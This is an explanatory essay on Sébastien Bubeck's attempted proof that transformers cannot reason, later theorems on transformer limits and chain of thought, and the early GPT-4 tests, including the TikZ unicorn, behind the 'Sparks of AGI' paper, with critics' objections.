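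A limit on computation per word cannot explain these errors. At each step, GPT-3 had already written the previous value, so it needed only that value and a sign to find the next one. Zhang and colleagues noted that generating text in sequence made GPT-3's process "more powerful" than that of their own models, which had to produce every value at once. So Bubeck's team knew by June 2022 that a limit on a single pass need not apply to a model that writes out its steps.

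### Bubeck's later version of the experiment

On *AI Frontiers*, Bubeck described LEGO as a comparison of two networks, one trained to solve systems of linear equations and the other trained on the same equations plus all of Wikipedia. After training on systems with three variables, the first network fails on systems with four, while the second can solve systems with four or five. He had described LEGO as "simple linear systems of equations" in the abstract of an earlier talk, Microsoft Research's *Physics of AI* (2023).

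The description is loose but has some basis, since b = −a is a linear equation. But each LEGO clause contains at most two variables, and the solver only has to follow a chain. BERT also learned from ordinary text before it learned from the puzzles.

Bubeck's explanation of the experiment changed more than his account of its details. In 2022, he and his co-authors attributed most of the benefit to two attention patterns and showed that training on random strings could provide much of it. In 2023, he said that diverse data had forced the second network to find unifying principles and basic components of intelligence. The experiment better supports the 2022 explanation. Bubeck used GPT-4 between the two accounts, which may have affected how he interpreted the older result.

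LEGO was probably not the impossibility project. The models trained for it were not autoregressive, the paper reports experiments instead of an impossibility theorem, and some of the models succeeded on longer chains.

### What a single layer cannot do

A later theorem illustrates what an impossibility proof can achieve. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) considers questions such as "What is the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father?", where the prompt names the father and gives his birthday. The model has to compose two functions, $g$, which maps a person to their father, and $f$, which maps a person to their birthday. The answer is $f(g(x))$, where $x$ is Chopin.

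Suppose that each function has $n$ entries, and that a transformer layer has $H$ attention heads, each of which passes on $d$ numbers with a precision of $p$ bits. Peng and colleagues prove that a single layer cannot answer all such questions correctly if

$$n\log_2 n>H(d+1)p.$$

The proof imagines three people. Faye knows $f$, Grace knows $g$, and Xavier knows $x$ and has to find $f(g(x))$. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier one message but cannot talk to each other. Grace can send $g(x)$. Faye doesn't know which entry of $f$ Xavier will need, so she has to send the whole list of values. There are $n^n$ possible lists, and it takes $n\log_2 n$ bits to distinguish them all. If her message is shorter, at least two different lists produce the same message, and Xavier cannot tell which value is right for an entry where they differ.

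A transformer layer has the same problem because attention computes a weighted average. In each head, the words that describe $f$ contribute $d$ numbers to the weighted sum and one number to the total weight, so all the information about $f$ has to fit into $H(d+1)p$ bits.

A layer of BERT's size has 12 heads with 64 numbers each. At 16 bits per number this makes 12,480 bits, so the theorem applies to lists of more than about 1,200 entries. For random lists of 2,000 entries, it guarantees an error rate of at least 14%, and this guaranteed minimum stays below one third however long the lists are. For a layer of GPT-3's size, with 96 heads and 128 numbers each, the threshold is about 14,000 entries. GPT-3 could originally accept only about 2,000 word fragments at a time, so its prompts could not be long enough for the theorem to apply.

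A second layer can remove this obstacle. The first layer brings the father's name to the position of the question, and the second looks up his birthday. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound breaks down for several layers. They also note that the same argument applies to a single look-up, such as Einstein's birthplace, if the answer has to appear at the last word of the question rather than at the name. The theorem therefore concerns how much information one round of attention can bring to one place, and is far from a general account of reasoning.

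For models with many layers, Peng and colleagues use a different argument. A program can reproduce a single pass of a transformer with very little working memory, which grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. Most experts believe that some problems need more memory, such as finding whether a series of allowed steps leads from a start to a goal. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve such problems at every size in one pass. The argument does not establish the size at which failure begins.

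*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a limit for models with several layers without relying on an unproved assumption of this kind. It treats each layer as a round of messages and shows that, for a given number of layers, a suitable sequence of functions is too hard once the functions are large enough. Peng explained in Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* that a larger model can solve harder problems, but that larger problems are hard for it too.

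### How written steps help

An autoregressive model can use more than one pass. It can first write that Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin, then use that name in the next pass to look up his birthday. This is called chain of thought. Each word the model writes allows another pass through all the layers, so the number of consecutive steps can grow with the length of the text.

Quanta Magazine reports that Haotian Ye and colleagues proved that chain of thought lets transformers solve a wider class of problems. Ye warned that the proof shows what a transformer could do in principle, and that real models may not learn to do it. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, is another theoretical paper on the subject. The forum post *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* interprets that paper as showing that transformers can reason generally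 when they generate text step by step, but adds that training on next-word prediction may not produce this ability.

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) studies training directly, using a version of LEGO in which the model writes the value of each variable in turn. Under its assumptions, transformers learn to solve longer chains than they trained on. Bubeck and his colleagues had tested for the same ability in 2022, but with models that could not write out their steps.

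Peng and colleagues prove that a single layer needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{n/(Hdp)}$ written steps to apply a function many times in a row. But the number of applications in their proof is itself of this order, so the result essentially means that many applications need many written steps, as they would for a person with a pencil. With the constants in the proof, the bound for a layer of BERT's size doesn't require even one step until the list has more than 100 million entries.

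### Why these limits do not prove "never"

All these lower bounds apply to a model of fixed size as the problem grows. People would fail such a test too, since nobody can read two lists of 14,000 names once and then answer any question that combines them, but this doesn't show that people cannot reason. To prove that autoregressive transformers never reason, Bubeck would have needed a task that any reasoner must be able to do and that no such model could do, whatever its size and however much it wrote.

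A bound can also be correct and still allow a model to solve a particular example. If Bubeck's proof was about a single pass, GPT-4 could have avoided the limit by writing out its steps. If it was about very long inputs, his example may have been too short for the limit to apply. The proof may also have contained a mistake. It is impossible to tell which happened without the theorem and the example.

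The positive theorems are also limited, because a model may not learn a method that its design allows. Quanta Magazine describes experiments in which Nouha Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications. It did very well on new problems of the same kinds. Its training included three-digit by three-digit and four-digit by two-digit problems, but it got only 2% of four-digit by three-digit problems right. Long multiplication uses the same steps in each case, so GPT-3 had evidently learned something narrower than the general method. No theorem about the architecture could have revealed this, so the researchers had to test the trained model on kinds of problems it had not seen.

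## Early access to GPT-4 in 2022 and the tests that changed Bubeck's mind

In autumn 2022 Bubeck tested an early version of GPT-4, months before OpenAI released the model to the public in March 2023. He and a few colleagues gave it tasks that they hoped nobody had set before, and judged the results by eye. This was much less rigorous than proving a theorem or running the LEGO experiments, but it changed his mind.

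### How GPT-4 came to Microsoft

On the 2025 Microsoft Research podcast, Gates recalled doubting that a language model could learn from a biology book as a person does. He had challenged OpenAI to build one that could get a 5, the top mark, in the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American pupils take for university credit. About six months later, OpenAI brought an early GPT-4 to a dinner at his house, where it answered most of the questions very well. One answer was completely wrong, but the others had been so good that the people at the dinner first suspected that they were the ones who were mistaken. They later understood that the model was weak at mathematics.

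On the Microsoft Research podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), Lee described his own first demonstration of the model. Greg Brockman of OpenAI showed the model, code-named Davinci 3, answering questions from the same exam. When Brockman asked for an explanation, the model used the word "because" and gave causes that ruled out the other options. Lee thought this should have been impossible, since he believed language models could only pick up correlations. He asked his colleague Eric Horvitz where the cause-and-effect analysis came from, and Horvitz had no idea. A model's explanation of its answer need not describe how it reached that answer, but the model had somehow produced a correct causal argument.

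This American Life's 2023 radio programme *Greetings, People Of Earth* dates the model's arrival at Microsoft to September 2022. Soon afterwards, a few employees got access on condition that they kept it secret. Lee picked the people from Microsoft Research, and his first choice was Bubeck. The group eventually had 14 researchers, some of whom met every Friday to compare results because they could not discuss them with anyone else.

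The researchers had early access to GPT-4 for their work on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, according to Bubeck's Twitter announcement of the results, which Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023) quotes. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times article from May 2023, puts the company's investment in OpenAI at $13 billion. As the testers' employer, Microsoft had a great deal to gain from a good result. But Lee had gone into the demonstration worried that Microsoft was spending too much on such models.

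### Which moment changed Bubeck's mind

In 2025 Bubeck said that he first encountered GPT-4 in a meeting with Gates and Lee. After his year of work on the impossibility proof, he had brought an example of a task he believed no LLM would ever be able to do. Gates mentioned the model he had seen at his house and suggested trying it, and GPT-4 solved the example on the spot. "That really, honestly, just changed my life," Bubeck said. He gave no date, but the meeting must have come after the dinner and probably came before Lee recruited him, since he seems not to have heard of the new model beforehand.

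He had told a different story in March 2023, on Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*. He said the group began with mathematical puzzles and poetry analysis, but the good answers left him unconvinced because they might have been somewhere on the internet, or the model might only have been matching patterns. He could not see how such simple components could add up to real intelligence. He woke up one night and asked for a drawing of a unicorn, and the result awed him. He did not mention the meeting. A third test may also have changed his mind. According to Khaleej Times, he said at an MIT seminar the same month that he had thought "What is going on?" when GPT-4 wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

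The stories are compatible if the meeting and the unicorn settled different questions. The solved example refuted a prediction about what LLMs could do, but Bubeck could still have suspected that the solution was in the training data. The unicorn persuaded him that GPT-4 was not just repeating what it had seen. The interviewers also asked about different things. In 2023 the host, Ashley Llorens, asked when the model had genuinely surprised him. In 2025 Lee asked about first encounters with the technology, and Gates, who was part of the story, was in the conversation.

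Parts of Bubeck's 2025 account still don't fit well. It is odd that he went on thinking GPT-4 could not be intelligent if he had just watched it do what he had spent a year trying to prove impossible. He also said in 2025 that he had seen understanding in DALL-E in 2021, but in 2023 he had contrasted GPT-4's grasp of a unicorn with all earlier AI systems. Lee did not remember Bubeck's first encounter with the model, and Gates added nothing when Bubeck described it. The 2023 account is the better guide to what impressed Bubeck at the time because he gave it within about six months of the events, and it gives no reason to think that the meeting didn't happen.

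The night of the unicorn test also has no exact date. This American Life places it within about a month of testing that began some time after the September demonstration, so it may well have been in October.

Eldan changed his mind more slowly. In the programme, "bullshit machine" describes his early view of language models, not Bubeck's. He compared the models to a party trick of his wife, a psychologist who has picked up enough phrases to pass for a mathematician for a couple of minutes. He expected a better model to fool people for a little longer. After many advanced mathematical conversations with GPT-4, he felt he was "running out of ammo" and gave up.

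### A unicorn in TikZ

TikZ is a language for drawing figures in LaTeX, the system mathematicians use to typeset papers. A TikZ program is mostly a list of shapes with coordinates. An animal's body might be an ellipse centred at (0, 0), and its head a smaller ellipse centred at (3, 2). If the head extends 0.5 above its centre, a horn has to start near (3, 2.5). Anyone who writes this code without seeing the picture has to keep track of where everything is.

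Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ and ran its code. The picture was crude, with an oval body, four rectangles for legs, little squares for hooves, a mane, and an oval head with a tiny yellow triangle on top. According to This American Life, this version of GPT-4 had been trained only on text, not images. Bubeck was impressed because the drawing was so abstract. It seemed to him to contain the concept of a unicorn, reduced to its parts.

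His argument depended on the drawing being new. He said on *AI Frontiers* that nobody would draw a unicorn in a mathematical language, so "there is no unicorn in TikZ online".

People who use TeX, the program underlying LaTeX, had in fact come close. In August 2017, karl (2017), in *texlive[44943] Master*, logged an update to TikZducks, a package for drawing rubber ducks, in a public collection of TeX software. The package grew out of an answer on the forum TeX Stack Exchange, and its manual includes a "unicorn duck" with a pink body, long hair and a horn. The code draws the head as an ellipse and the horn as a small triangle at the top of it. GPT-4's unicorn was also pink and combined the same two shapes in the same way.

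A duck has no hooves or horse's body, so copying this program would not have produced Bubeck's picture. A later manual, *The TikZlings package* (samcarter, 2022), lists 24 more figures. None is a horse or a unicorn, though they can wear many of the ducks' accessories. But these packages are a tiny part of the TikZ code on the internet. Websites also contain many drawings in SVG, another language that describes pictures by shapes and coordinates, including some of unicorns. Translating one of these into TikZ would take more than copying, but less than working out how to draw a unicorn from descriptions in prose. OpenAI did not disclose what GPT-4 had trained on, so Bubeck could not rule out such sources by searching the web.

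### Removing the horn

Ece Kamar, another Microsoft researcher, raised the same objection when Bubeck told her that GPT-4 could make images. She was sure that it had memorized a pink unicorn. The researchers then took the code GPT-4 had written for its unicorn, deleted the part that drew the horn, and turned the figure to face the other way. They gave the altered code to a new session of GPT-4, explained that the code drew a unicorn without a horn, and asked it to add the horn. GPT-4 put the horn on the head.

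The reversal makes this a much better test than the original drawing. In the example above, the reversal would move the head from (3, 2) to (−3, 2). A model that had memorized the original program would put the horn back near (3, 2.5), in the air above the tail. To place it correctly, GPT-4 had to identify the head among the remaining shapes and find its top. It could not look up its earlier drawing, because each session started with no record of previous ones.

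There may have been an easier way to find the head than interpreting an arrangement of ovals. Code often contains comments for human readers, such as the word "head" next to the code that draws it. Kamar recalled that they could "strip down all of the code", which may mean that they removed any comments, but she did not go into detail.

If there were no such clues, the result makes it very unlikely that GPT-4 was reciting a stored program. It could still have learned from thousands of other drawings that a small oval next to a large one is usually a head, and that horns go on top. But people who know where a horn belongs have learned something similar, and GPT-4 applied it to a figure that was new in this form. The test is weaker evidence of the kind of reasoning Bubeck had doubted, because finding the head and adding a triangle takes two or three steps, fewer than most of the chains in LEGO.

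Others have since reused the prompt. For example, brsolo's *Unicorn-Test* collects TikZ unicorns drawn by models whose parameters anyone can download. According to the project's description, this is not a good test, but it may be better than the alternatives because it is too silly for anyone to game deliberately.

### Nine eggs, a cat and a proof in rhyme

The researchers also asked for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They chose an odd collection so that the question would not be on the internet. ChatGPT, the older model, suggested standing the bottle on a flat surface, balancing the nail on the bottle and placing the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 started with the book and arranged the eggs on it in three rows of three, spaced apart to share the weight. It then put the laptop on the eggs, the bottle on the laptop, and the nail on the bottle cap with its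 point upwards.

Bubeck called this "absolutely the right answer". The order is sensible, but some of the details are not. Khaleej Times quotes GPT-4's claim that the laptop would fit snugly within the boundaries of the book and the eggs, although most laptops are larger than most books. Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance* quotes GPT-4's explanation that the nail's sharp tip would stop it from rolling or sliding off the bottle. The nail's position is a good one, but a nail can stand upside down because its head is flat, and the tip doesn't help.

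GPT-4 probably hadn't memorized the whole answer. Most of it follows from the common advice to put large, flat things at the bottom and small ones at the top. The eggs are the best part, because that advice doesn't explain how to put a laptop on top of something round and fragile. GPT-4 did this by arranging the eggs in a grid to spread the load.

Lee's favourite test is easier to explain by memorization. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. Mark moves it to a box and leaves too, and then both come back. Where does each of them think the cat is? GPT-4 answered correctly that John would think it was in the basket and Mark would think it was in the box. It added that the cat would think it was in the box, and that the box and the basket would think nothing because they are not sentient. Psychologists have long used puzzles like this to study when children learn that other people can have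 false beliefs, so GPT-4 had almost certainly trained on many of them. The rhyming proof has the same weakness, because Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is in many textbooks and GPT-4 only had to put it into verse.

### Why Bubeck avoided benchmarks, and what critics made of the alternative

Bubeck had good reason to invent tasks. BIG-bench, a large set of test questions from Google, contains a code meant to reveal whether a model has been trained on the set. GPT-4 could reproduce the code, and Bubeck concluded that it had been trained on all of BIG-bench. This proves only that some text containing the code was in the training data, but that was enough to make good scores on the questions worthless as evidence.

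He also distrusted exams written for people. On a website with mock interviews for software engineers, GPT-4 scored better than every human user on the Amazon questions. Bubeck thought it would be misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire it, because interviewers take for granted that a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, and GPT-4 would not.

The researchers published their tests in March 2023 in a 155-page paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that can do anything the human brain can. The linguist Emily Bender, who had read only parts of the paper, argued on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 that its tests lacked construct validity. A test has construct validity if it measures what its users want to measure. Bender said that a bar exam measures knowledge lawyers need, but that nobody had shown it measures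 anything interesting in a language model. She thought the same was true of the tests in the paper. Bubeck agreed with her about exams, but they disagreed about whether a sufficiently strange question avoids the problem.

Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that companies were using the format of research papers for publicity. He pointed out that the authors call their approach subjective and informal in their introduction, and concede that it may not meet rigorous scientific standards. Talia Ringer, a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, was less critical in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), finding "some interesting phenomena" in the paper but also "some really over-the-top claims".

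The best-known examples are single prompts that the researchers chose themselves. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate of only 5%. Kamar acknowledged that GPT-4's abilities were "not always consistent", and it played tic-tac-toe terribly. This is a serious gap in the evidence for general intelligence. It matters less for Bubeck's old thesis, because he had tried to prove that such models could *never* reason, and one genuine case is enough to refute that. But it is hard to show that a case is genuine without knowing what the model had trained on and how it arrived at the answer.

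Outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same model. The researchers had used a version that had not yet been trained against hate speech and misinformation, and Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful. Lee said on Microsoft Research's podcast that GPT-4 had also steadily evolved over the months of testing and invented fewer and fewer facts. A unicorn drawn by the public model therefore could not have refuted Bubeck or confirmed exactly what he saw.

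### The doubts Bubeck kept

By March 2023 Bubeck was calling GPT-4 intelligent, but he said on *AI Frontiers* that it could not plan ahead. In one sum, for example, it picked a digit to change without trying the alternatives. It also remembered nothing from one session to the next, and there was no easy way to teach it a new concept. He said that with memory and learning it would qualify as AGI in the full sense.

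GPT-4 also made things up. When the researchers asked where to find the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, it gave gate C2 instead of B3. Bubeck thought some of its arithmetic errors were similar. GPT-4 calculated better when it wrote out every step, but it often skipped one, as though it had "hallucinated" that the step was unnecessary. A second session of GPT-4 was good at catching made-up details in a summary, because it could compare the summary with the original text, but it was much less help with facts about the world. Bubeck did not know whether anyone could fix such errors or whether they were fatal for LLMs.

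He thought GPT-4's clearest limit was that it could not produce new knowledge. It could not prove theorems that people did not already know how to prove. He considered it plausible, but not certain, that a later model would, and such a proof would show unambiguously that a model could produce new knowledge. He then imagined that GPT-5 might prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof would be in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, but no human would understand its concepts. He asked whether that would be what people had wanted.

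A Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis arrived in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It was too long for anyone to check by reading, which made Bubeck's question about understanding a practical one. Within a week there was a 76,000-line version, which Michael Rubinstein also checked by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).
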